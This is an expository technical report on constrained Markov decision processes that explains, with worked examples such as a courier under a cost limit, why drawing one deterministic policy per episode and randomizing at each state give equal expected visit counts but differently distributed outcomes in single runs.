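# Drawing one deterministic policy per episode versus randomizing at each state

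## The two ways to randomize a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts over time in an uncertain environment. The agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and possibly a cost, and moves to a next state with probabilities that may be unknown. Researchers in operations research, electrical engineering and computer science have used the model since the 1950s for problems such as inventory control and telecommunications.

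An agent that has to keep its expected cost under a limit sometimes does best by randomizing. It can draw one deterministic policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end, or it can draw a new action at each step. Both methods can give the same average reward and cost but produce very different individual runs.

### States, actions and policies

In *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Shwartz define a Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, the actions available in each state, the transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. An episode is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end.

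Each step of an episode brings a reward $r(s,a)$, and in many models also a cost $c(s,a)$, both of which depend on the state $s$ and the action $a$. The total reward is the sum over the steps. Often the reward of step $t$ is first multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the total is a plain sum. Costs add up in the same way. Because outcomes are random, planners usually work with expected totals, which are averages over all possible episodes. The realized cost is the total cost of one particular run.

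A policy is a rule for picking actions. In its most general form, it may use the whole history of the episode and the current time. A stationary policy uses only the current state. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, and in this report the term implies a stationary policy unless the text mentions time or history. A per-state randomized policy is also stationary, but it gives each state a set of action probabilities, and the agent draws a new action at every visit, independently of earlier draws. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that the field has no standard terminology and that authors disagree even on whether "stationary" implies the absence of randomness.

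Randomness is unnecessary when there is a single objective. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting point at once. Intuitively, randomizing cannot help because the expected value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Averaging becomes useful when there is a second criterion, as in a constrained MDP, where the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. Expected cost is the mean total cost over both the agent's own draws and the environment's chance events. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Averaging a policy whose expected cost is above the limit with one whose expected cost is well below it can give an expected cost exactly at the limit.

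Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, illustrate this with a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 time units and an expected travel time below 27. No deterministic rule achieves both, even if it can use the number of times the commuter has tried the train. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random between two such rules, one of which is to always take the train and the other to try the train twice and then cycle.

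### Counting visits

To compare two ways of randomizing, one needs a summary of behaviour that applies to both. The usual one is the occupancy measure, the expected, possibly discounted, number of times that each state-action pair occurs. For an episode of $T$ steps it is

$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t = s,\ A_t = a\}\right],$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The expectation covers every source of chance, including any draw that the agent makes before the first step. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same formula for runs that never end. There a discount factor below 1 keeps the counts finite: with $\gamma = 0.9$, the counts over all state-action pairs add up to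 $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

Expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts. The reward at step $t$ equals the sum of $r(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t = s, A_t = a\}$ over all pairs, since exactly one of the indicators is 1. Multiplying by the discount, adding up the steps and taking the expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r(S_t,A_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The same steps with $c$ in place of $r$ give the expected cost. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward and expected cost, for any reward and cost functions of this additive kind.

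The counts also make constrained problems easier to solve. Feinberg and Shwartz write that dynamic programming, the standard method for a single objective, usually cannot handle constraints directly, and that convex methods such as linear programming suit them better. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear conditions, and occupancy measures fit that form. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists the conditions for episodes of fixed length: no count is negative, the counts match the initial state, and the probability flowing into a state equals the probability flowing out. In that paper, each step $h$ has its own count, which is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that step. Summing these counts over the steps gives the undiscounted version of $\mu$.

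### A courier with a cost limit

A courier takes ten steps, all in the same state. At each step the courier chooses "fast", which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or "careful", which has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The expected total cost may be at most 1, and there is no discounting.

The state never changes, so there are only two deterministic policies. "Always fast" has a cost of 10, which exceeds the limit, while "always careful" is feasible but yields no reward. A policy that depends on the time step could choose fast exactly once, but a deterministic policy that depends only on the state must take the same action at every step.

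The linear program has two unknowns, the expected number of fast steps and the expected number of careful steps. They must be non-negative and add up to 10. The cost limit caps the expected number of fast steps at 1, and the expected reward equals that number, so the best solution is 1 fast step and 9 careful ones, with an expected reward of 1. No policy can do better, because every unit of reward in this example comes with a unit of cost.

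One way to achieve those two numbers is an ex ante lottery, which is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one policy before the episode and follows it to the end. The courier draws "always fast" with probability 0.1 and "always careful" with probability 0.9. These two policies are the lottery's support, the set of policies with positive probability. The expected number of fast steps is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, and the expected number of careful steps is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

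The other way is to use a per-state randomized policy. The courier makes a new draw at each of the ten steps, choosing "fast" with probability 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 to the expected fast count and 0.9 to the expected careful count, so the totals are again 1 and 9.

| Rule | Expected fast steps | Expected careful steps | Expected reward | Expected cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
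| Always fast | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Lottery, one draw before the episode | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Fresh draw at each step | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and under standard conditions it extends to MDPs with many states. In the courier's case, it holds because expected values add up whether or not the steps depend on one another.

The two methods differ in what the agent must remember. The courier with the lottery must remember the result of the draw for ten steps, while the courier who draws afresh at each state can forget each result right after using it. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, describe controllers as small automata with a memory state. In these terms, the lottery randomizes the initial memory state, whereas the per-state policy randomizes the output.

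### Where the two methods come from

Game theorists drew the distinction first. In a game with several moves, a player can randomize over complete plans for the whole game, called a mixed strategy, or over the available actions at each move, called a behaviour strategy. Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credited behaviour strategies to Harold Kuhn, whose *Extensive Games* appeared in 1950. Thompson gave two reasons to study them. A "player" may be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan between plays or communicate well enough during them, so separate draws at each move are the natural model. It can also be easier to solve a game in behaviour strategies first and then convert the answer into a mixed strategy.

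Kuhn showed that a player who forgets nothing can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent behaviour strategy. Aumann extended the comparison to infinite games in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964). Economists still use the distinction. Foo and Schipper (2025) describe a mixed strategy as mixing "ex ante", before play begins, and the term has the same meaning in "ex ante lottery".

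In control theory, work on randomized policies grew out of constrained problems. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of constrained MDPs to a chapter on state-action frequencies in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Derman proved that, in models where every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, some stationary, possibly randomized, policy is optimal under the constraints. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, then gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost without that restriction on the model.

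Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied the case closest to the courier's, with one reward and one cost limit, both averaged over a long run. They assumed that some fixed state remains reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy. They found that if any policy can meet the limit, the optimum is either a deterministic policy or one in which the agent tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies. For the courier, these two would be "always fast" and "always careful", with "fast" chosen with probability 0.1. The lottery uses the same two policies and the same odds, and differs only in when the coin is tossed. Beutler and Ross call the step-by-step version a "mixed policy", while a game theorist would use "mixed" for the single draw at the start.

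Ross's *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) extended the theory to several constraints. In models like Derman's with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most $K$ states. Ross also proved that with a single constraint, the agent can avoid randomizing entirely by following a suitable round-robin schedule, similar to the courier's clock. Eitan Altman's later textbook on constrained MDPs collected much of this theory and became the field's usual reference.

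Several works, including *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025), study when it suffices to draw one policy at the start from a finite set of deterministic policies. In a recent application, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the optimal solution randomizes once, at the first step, and then follows the drawn deterministic policy. The draw needs at most one more policy than there are independent binding constraints; the courier has one constraint and needs two policies.

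### What equal counts leave open

The courier's occupancy measure consists of two numbers, both averages over all possible episodes. Under the lottery, an episode is either fast throughout or careful throughout, while fresh draws can produce any number of fast steps from zero to ten. Counting each step separately would not reveal this difference, because any given step, such as the third, has a 0.1 probability of being fast under both methods.

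The two methods differ in whether the choices at different steps are correlated. Suppose the courier chooses "fast" at the first step. If the courier drew one policy at the start, the remaining nine steps will also be fast, whereas if the courier draws again at each step, the probability of "fast" at the second step is still 0.1.

A full description of behaviour is therefore the episode distribution, which gives the probability of every complete sequence of states and actions. It determines the occupancy measure, but many episode distributions can share the same occupancy measure. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on the occupancy measure, so they are the same for the courier's two methods. The probability that a single run costs more than 1 depends on the episode distribution, so it can differ even when the occupancy measures are equal. This raises the questions of which other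 properties can differ in this way, and when they matter to someone who has to live with the outcome of one run.

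## Why both reach the same expected visit counts

The courier makes ten choices in the same state whatever happens, so the lottery's probability of 0.1 also works as the probability of choosing "fast" at each step. In most MDPs, an agent's actions affect how often it visits each state, so a lottery's probabilities differ from the action probabilities of the matching per-state policy. Every lottery still has a matching per-state policy, and vice versa, if the model is finite and every policy has finite expected visit counts.

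Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and actions and a given probability distribution for the first state. Suppose also that the discount factor is below 1, or that the model is absorbing, meaning that every policy reaches an end state, where nothing more happens, in finite expected time. The occupancy measures of all policies then form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a polygon. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, and every point is the occupancy measure of some per-state randomized policy and also of some lottery. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) gives this description for discounted models, including policies that use the time step or the whole history.

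The same argument works for discounted and absorbing models. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) note that one can treat the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues after each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the discounted count of a state-action pair equals its undiscounted expected count in a model where every step has a 10% chance of being the last.

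### The flow equations

Let $\nu(s)$ be the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and let $p(s \mid s',a')$ be the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. Every occupancy measure satisfies one equation per state:

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = \nu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a'), \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The left side is the expected number of visits to $s$. The right side is the probability of starting in $s$ plus the expected number of arrivals from any state, including $s$ itself. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the two sides as the time spent in a state and the incoming flow. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the agent arrives one step after it leaves the previous state. In an absorbing model without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the end state has no equation.

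The probability of being in $s$ at step $t+1$ is the sum, over all pairs $(s',a')$, of the probability of that pair at step $t$ times $p(s \mid s',a')$. Multiplying by the discount and adding up the steps gives the equation. This derivation assumes only that the next state depends on the current state and action alone. How the agent picked the action doesn't matter, so the equation holds for a lottery as well as for a per-state policy.

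The equations are linear, so the shape has flat sides. It is bounded because the counts add up to the expected discounted length of an episode, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discounted model. For an undiscounted model, *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that if every deterministic policy has finite counts, so does every other policy. The proof treats the count as a reward. Some deterministic policy maximizes the expected total, so no policy can exceed that total.

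A corner of the polytope is a point that is not an average of two other points in it. The occupancy measure of a deterministic policy must be a corner. If it were an average of two other points, any state-action pair with a zero count in the average would have a zero count in both points, because counts cannot be negative. Both points would therefore come from policies that take the deterministic policy's action in every state they visit. These policies would give the same counts, so the two points could not be different.

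Every corner comes from a deterministic policy. By a standard fact about linear programs, a corner has no more positive unknowns than equations. Each visited state contributes one equation and needs at least one action with a positive count, because the agent has to do something there. So at a corner, each visited state has exactly one action with a positive count, and the policy is deterministic in every state it visits.

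Any point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A lottery that draws deterministic policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ has the occupancy measure $\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the occupancy measure of policy $i$. Every point of the polytope is therefore the occupancy measure of some lottery. This proves that a matching lottery exists, but finding one takes an explicit conversion.

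### From a lottery to a per-state policy

Suppose that an agent starts in the only state of a small model and can choose "stay" or "quit". Quitting ends the episode. After staying, the agent returns to the state with probability 0.9, and otherwise the episode ends. There is no discounting. Write $x$ for the expected number of stays and $q$ for the expected number of quits. The flow equation is

$$x + q = 1 + 0.9x, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.1x + q = 1.$$

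The polytope is a line segment. "Always stay" is at one end, with 10 expected stays and no quits, and "always quit" is at the other, with no stays and 1 quit. A lottery that picks each policy with probability 1/2 is at the midpoint, with 5 expected stays and 0.5 expected quits.

To find the matching per-state policy, add up the weighted counts and divide by the state's total:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

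The state has 5.5 expected visits, 5 of which are stays, so the policy should stay with probability $5/5.5 = 10/11$. Under this policy, the agent returns after each visit with probability $0.9 \times 10/11 = 9/11$, so the expected number of visits is $1/(1 - 9/11) = 5.5$. Of these, $5.5 \times 10/11 = 5$ are stays and $5.5 \times 1/11 = 0.5$ are quits.

Averaging the action probabilities directly gives too few expected visits. The resulting policy stays with probability 1/2, so the agent returns with probability 0.45 after each visit. It makes $1/0.55 \approx 1.82$ visits on average and chooses to stay on half of them.

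| Rule | Expected visits | Expected stays | Expected quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always quit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery, 1/2 on each policy | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fresh draw, stay with probability 10/11 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Fresh draw, stay with probability 1/2 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The naive average is wrong because the two policies visit the state at different rates. Half of all episodes follow "always stay", but they account for 5 of the 5.5 expected visits. In general, an action's matching probability in a state is the fraction of the lottery's expected visits to that state that come from policies choosing that action. When every policy in the support visits the state equally often, as with the courier, this fraction equals the probability that the lottery picks a policy choosing that action.

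The division works for any solution of the flow equations. Let $m(s) = \sum_a \mu(s,a)$, and replace $\mu(s',a')$ by $m(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s')$ in the flow equations to get

$$m(s) = \nu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} m(s') \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, p(s \mid s',a').$$

The expected visits of the policy $\pi$ satisfy the same equations. The difference between any two solutions would have to stay the same after each further step, but discounting or the approaching end of the episode shrinks it towards zero, so the difference must be zero and there is only one solution. So $\pi$ visits each state $m(s)$ times in expectation and takes action $a$ there $m(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a)$ times. If the lottery never visits a state, $\pi$ can take any action there. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same rule with counts multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that they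 add up to 1. This factor cancels in the division.

The conversion preserves the expected number of visits over an episode but may change when they happen. Under the 50/50 lottery, the agent stays at the first step with probability 1/2. If it returns to the state, it must have drawn "always stay", so it stays with probability 1 on every later visit. Each episode has 1 first visit and 4.5 expected later visits, so the probability of staying, averaged over visits, is $(1 \times 0.5 + 4.5 \times 1)/5.5 = 10/11$. The per-state policy uses this average at every visit, including the first.

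A policy that could also use the time step would not need to average. Piunovskiy and Zhang cite the Derman–Strauch lemma, by which a policy that depends only on the state and the time step can reproduce any policy's probability of each state-action pair at every step. Both conversions also assume that the agent can recognize its state, and the first can fail if the agent mistakes one state for another.

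### From a per-state policy to a lottery

The reverse conversion removes the randomness one state at a time. Let $\pi$ be a per-state policy and $s$ a state it visits. Each action $a$ that $\pi$ takes with positive probability at $s$ gives a variant that always takes $a$ at $s$ and follows $\pi$ everywhere else. Let $m_a(s)$ be that variant's expected number of visits to $s$. We want weights $w_a$ such that drawing one variant at the start of each episode, with probability $w_a$, gives the same occupancy measure as $\pi$.

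Only one variant ever takes action $a$ at $s$, and it does so on every visit. The lottery's expected count of the pair $(s,a)$ is therefore $w_a\, m_a(s)$. Setting this equal to the original count gives

$$w_a = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{m_a(s)}.$$

So the weight is the original policy's expected count of the pair, divided by what that count would be if the agent always chose $a$ at $s$. No other weights could work. We still need to check that the weights add up to 1 and that the counts agree in the other states.

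Let $H$ be the probability that the agent ever reaches $s$, and let $R_a$ be the probability that it returns to $s$ after taking $a$ there. (With discounting, the survival reading of $\gamma$ lets one treat these as probabilities too.) All variants behave alike until they reach $s$, so they share the same $H$. The expected number of visits is a geometric series, $H + HR_a + HR_a^2 + \dots$, so $m_a(s) = H/(1-R_a)$. The original policy returns with the average probability $\bar R = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s) R_b$, and its expected number of visits is $H/(1-\bar R)$. Substituting both into the formula for the weight gives

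$$w_a = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{1-R_a}{1-\bar R}.$$

The numerators for all the actions add up to $1 - \bar R$, so the weights add up to 1. An action that tends to bring the agent back gets a smaller weight in the lottery than its probability in the per-state policy.

Before the first visit to $s$, the expected visit counts at the other states are the same for every variant. After each visit to $s$, the expected counts until the next return depend only on the action taken at $s$. The lottery and the original policy take each action at $s$ equally often in expectation, so their expected total visit counts are the same at every state.

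The agent that stays with probability 10/11 has an expected count of 5 stays, compared with 10 if it always stayed, so "always stay" has weight $5/10 = 1/2$. Its expected count of quits is 0.5, compared with 1 if it always quit, so "always quit" has the other 1/2. The agent that stays with probability 1/2 corresponds to a different lottery, in which "always stay" has a probability of only $0.91/10 \approx 1/11$.

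Denardo and colleagues credit an earlier explicit formula to Altman and give this simpler one. In *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012), Feinberg and Rothblum show exactly when one can split a policy at a single state in more general models, and give sufficient conditions for splitting it at all states. They also give an efficient algorithm for finite discounted or absorbing models.

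Efficiency matters because splitting every variant again at the next state can multiply the number of policies. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. The algorithm avoids this by removing one policy at a time from the counts. In the version that Denardo and colleagues describe, it works roughly as follows:

1. Pick any deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive counts.
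2. Give it the largest weight that the remaining counts allow, and subtract its weighted counts.
3. At least one surplus action now has a count of zero. Drop that action, switch to another one in its state, and repeat.

Each round eliminates at least one surplus action. If the original policy uses $m$ more actions than it visits states, the lottery needs at most $m+1$ deterministic policies. With one surplus action in each of 20 states, the lottery needs at most 21 policies. The algorithm can order them so that each differs from the next in exactly one state, although some may then have zero weight.

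Denardo and colleagues show this with an agent that starts in one of two states with equal probability and never leaves it. At each step, the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. With a discount factor of 0.5, every state-action pair has an expected discounted count of 0.5. If the algorithm starts with "first action in both states", that policy gets a weight of 1/2 and uses up two surplus actions at once. "Second action in both states" gets the other 1/2. These policies differ in both states, so a list in which consecutive policies differ in only one state needs a third policy between them, with zero weight.

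The agent could instead draw between "first action in one state, second in the other" and the reverse, or draw all four deterministic policies with probability 1/4 each. All these lotteries have the same occupancy measure. An occupancy measure therefore determines the per-state policy in every visited state, but more than one lottery can produce it.

### How much randomness a constrained agent needs

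A constrained problem adds $K$ limits on expected costs to the flow equations. Each limit is one more linear condition, so it allows one more positive unknown at a corner of the feasible region. An optimal corner therefore has at most $K$ more positive counts than there are visited states. The extra actions could all be in one state or spread over several, so the agent has to randomize in at most $K$ states. A limit that the optimum doesn't reach doesn't allow an extra action.

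The splitting result turns this policy into a lottery over at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. Feinberg and Shwartz proved both bounds for discounted models in 1996, even with countably many states. For finite models, Denardo and colleagues add that an optimal lottery exists in which consecutive policies differ in exactly one state. With one cost limit, the agent can therefore draw one of two policies that differ in only one state.

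If each stay earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most 5, the best point on the stay-or-quit segment is the midpoint. The agent can reach it by staying with probability 10/11 in one state or by drawing one of two deterministic policies with equal odds. Some planners rely on this equivalence. For instance, *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) writes randomized policies as mixtures of deterministic ones.

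The bound of $K+1$ applies to an optimal solution, but matching the expected reward and all $K$ expected costs of an arbitrary policy may take $K+2$ deterministic policies. The possible combinations of these $K+1$ expected totals form a shape of up to $K+1$ dimensions, and a point inside it can require one more corner than the number of dimensions. An optimal solution needs one fewer policy because it lies on the boundary.

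This explains an apparent conflict with *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, the December 2025 paper by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, which gives a bound of $d+1$. In that paper, $d$ counts all the criteria, including the objective, and the result covers every policy, optimal or not. The paper also shows that the smallest number of policies that suffices is one more than the dimension of the smallest face of the set of occupancy measures that contains a measure with the required totals. A face can be a corner, an edge or a side, for example. In the stay-or-quit model, the two end points have dimension 0 and need one policy, while any point between them needs two.

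### Infinite state spaces and endless episodes

These results extend to much larger models under assumptions that limit the visit counts. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau allow very general state spaces but require bounded rewards and a uniformly absorbing model. In a uniformly absorbing model, the expected time remaining after step $n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. Feinberg and Rothblum had already shown that an optimal lottery over $K+1$ deterministic policies exists in uniformly absorbing models with compact action sets and suitable continuity conditions.

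Per-state randomization has a similar bound. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that in a uniformly absorbing model, the agent can match any policy's expected totals by choosing afresh at each state among $d+1$ deterministic policies, with probabilities that depend on the state. If no single state ever has positive probability, as with a continuous sensor reading, one deterministic policy is enough, roughly because the state itself supplies the randomness. For example, an agent could act fast on a tenth of the possible readings instead of drawing a random number.

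Piunovskiy and Zhang relax a different assumption by allowing some policies to run forever with infinite counts. They prove that every corner of the set of finite occupancy measures still comes from a deterministic policy. They also show that with $K$ constraints there is an optimal lottery over $K+1$ deterministic policies. For this second result, they assume that costs are non-negative, the action set is compact, the model is suitably continuous, and some feasible policy has a finite objective. They also assume that any policy with infinite counts has an infinite expected cost on at least one criterion, which rules it out as a solution.

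Their result guarantees that an optimal lottery exists, but not that every per-state policy has a lottery with the same expected visit counts. For example, suppose we change the stay-or-quit model so that "stay" always returns the agent to the state. Staying with probability 10/11 at each visit then gives 10 expected stays and 1 quit. But "always quit" has no stays and "always stay" has infinitely many, so no lottery over the two can have 10 expected stays.

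Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example in which a policy that randomizes at each state has a finite expected cost that no lottery over deterministic policies can match. The agent starts by moving to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and each later step costs 1. In state 1 it can wait or move to state 2, and in state 2 it can wait or try to leave, which succeeds half the time. A deterministic policy has to never wait to end in finite expected time, and its expected cost is then 2.5. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin on each step in state 1 to decide whether to wait, and never waits in state 2, its expected cost is 3. A lottery that draws only policies that never wait has an expected cost of 2.5, and one that can draw any other deterministic policy has an infinite expected cost.

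The cost limit in the example is 3 and the objective is always zero, so every policy that meets the limit is optimal. The coin-tossing policy is therefore optimal and has no equivalent lottery, although the agent also has an equally good deterministic policy.

### Long-run averages

Many control problems have no natural end, and designers often care about the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in each state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that these shares need not converge if the policy changes over time. For example, if an agent alternates between two actions in ever longer blocks, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, its running average never settles.

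Converting a lottery over policies to a per-state policy can fail even when the long-run share of time spent in each state converges. Suppose an agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or move to state 2, which it can never leave. A lottery draws "always stay" or "move" with equal probability. The agent then spends all its time in state 1 in half of the episodes and almost all of it in state 2 in the other half, so the expected long-run share of each state is 1/2.

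No per-state randomized policy gives these shares. If its probability of moving is zero, the agent spends all its time in state 1. With any positive probability, the agent eventually moves, and the long-run share of state 2 is 1.

The division rule fails here because the agent moves at most once, and one step has no effect on an infinite average. The long-run share is 1/2 for "stay in state 1" and 0 for "move". Dividing each share by their sum gives staying a probability of 1, so the agent never reaches state 2.

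With discounting, the rule works for the same model. At $\gamma = 0.99$, "always stay" has an expected discounted count of 100 stays, and the other policy has 1 move. The 50/50 lottery has 50 stays and 0.5 moves, so the matching policy moves with probability $0.5/50.5 = 1/101$ at each step. It takes 101 steps on average to move, which is close to the discount horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the matching probability approaches zero, and at zero the agent never moves.

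The problem arises because the model can have several recurrent classes, which are groups of states that an agent keeps revisiting and never leaves once it enters. Under "always stay", state 1 and state 2 are each a separate class. Ross's bound of $K$ randomizing states in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* applies when every deterministic policy has only one such class, so it does not cover this case.

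One remedy is to let the policy change over time or use memory. Here the agent could toss a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to move, and stay forever if it doesn't. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) describes an approach by Krass and Vrieze in which the agent starts with one policy and later switches to a second, using a marker to record whether it has switched. The paper's own method finds a stationary policy that meets given long-run shares whenever one exists, but none exists in the two-state example.

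Another remedy is to optimize over lotteries from the start. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) does this for problems with one constraint, where a lottery between two policies is enough to reach an optimum.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, the September 2026 paper by Sun and Pappas, uses a single draw for the same reason. In their model, a scheduler decides which of $K$ sensors may report on which source, within a transmission limit for each sensor and one for the whole system. A deterministic scheduler may stop updating a source, which freezes the receiver's estimate of that source at its last value. Different frozen values can put the system in different recurrent classes, with different long-run costs.

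Sun and Pappas therefore define their lottery over pairs, each consisting of a deterministic policy and one of its recurrent classes. After the draw, the scheduler steers the system into the chosen class and then follows the policy. This steering takes finite time, so it doesn't affect the long-run averages. The scheduler needs at most $K+1$ pairs although there are $K+1$ limits, because only one sensor transmits at a time, so the system's transmission frequency is the sum of the sensors' frequencies.

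The steering step requires that the scheduler can get from any state to any other under some policy. This condition also makes the failure of per-state randomization less severe. If the agent in the two-state example could move back from state 2, it could switch states with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and still spend half its time in each state. The lottery achieves the same split with no switching in the long run. A per-state policy can get arbitrarily close to this result by making $\varepsilon$ smaller, but it can't reach it.

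## How single episodes differ when expected visits agree

An occupancy measure doesn't determine which choices occur together in one episode, and sometimes no single run looks like the average at all.

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) distinguishes a policy's expected occupancy from its empirical occupancy, which counts the visits in the runs that happened. In one of its examples, an agent leaves its first state for one of two others and stays there forever. Suppose it picks each with probability 1/2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the counts are scaled to add up to 1. The expected occupancy is then 0.1 for the first state and 0.45 for each of the others. In any single run, one of the two later states has 0.9 and the other has 0.

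That agent makes only one random choice, so it doesn't matter whether it draws before the episode or in the first state. With several choices, the timing of the draws affects how the choices combine.

### The courier's total cost

Under the courier's lottery, the total cost over the ten steps is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With a fresh draw at each step, the total follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly $k$ fast steps is

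$$\binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k}.$$

| Total cost | Lottery | Fresh draw at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 19.4% |
| 3 to 9 | 0% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Both columns have a mean of 1. Under the lottery, far more of the courier's runs cost nothing, but a tenth incur the maximum cost. With fresh draws, only about 0.16% of runs cost 5 or more.

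The lottery's variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is $0.9 \times (0-1)^2 + 0.1 \times (10-1)^2 = 9$. The variance for fresh draws is $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$.

To see where the tenfold difference comes from, write $C_t$ for the cost of step $t$. The variance of the total cost $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(C_t) + 2\sum_{t<u} \mathrm{Cov}(C_t, C_u).$$

Under both methods, each step is fast with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.09 and the first sum is 0.9. The covariance of two steps is the probability that both are fast, minus $0.1 \times 0.1$. With fresh draws, this is zero. Under the lottery, both steps are fast with probability 0.1, so the covariance is 0.09. The 45 pairs of steps together add $2 \times 45 \times 0.09 = 8.1$.

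No ten-step run with this mean can have a more variable cost than the courier's lottery. The cost $C$ never exceeds 10, so $C^2 \le 10C$, and the expected value of $C^2$ is at most 10. Subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, gives a variance of at most 9.

### Variance within and between policies

In most MDPs the environment is random too, so the cost of a run can vary even after the agent has drawn a deterministic policy. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two sources. If $D$ is the drawn policy,

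$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid D]\big).$$

The first term is the variance of the cost under each policy, averaged over the draw. The second is the variance of the policies' expected costs. If a lottery picks a policy with expected cost $c_1$ with probability $w$ and otherwise one with expected cost $c_2$, the second term is $w(1-w)(c_1-c_2)^2$.

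Each of the courier's deterministic policies has a fixed cost, so the lottery's variance in cost, $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 9$, is entirely between policies. A courier who randomizes at each step follows the same stochastic policy in every episode, so all the variance in that courier's cost is within the policy.

In the stay-or-quit model with a cost of 1 per stay, "always stay" has a mean cost of 10 and a variance of 90, while "always quit" costs nothing. The 50/50 lottery between these policies therefore has a variance of $(90+0)/2 = 45$ within policies and $0.25 \times 10^2 = 25$ between them.

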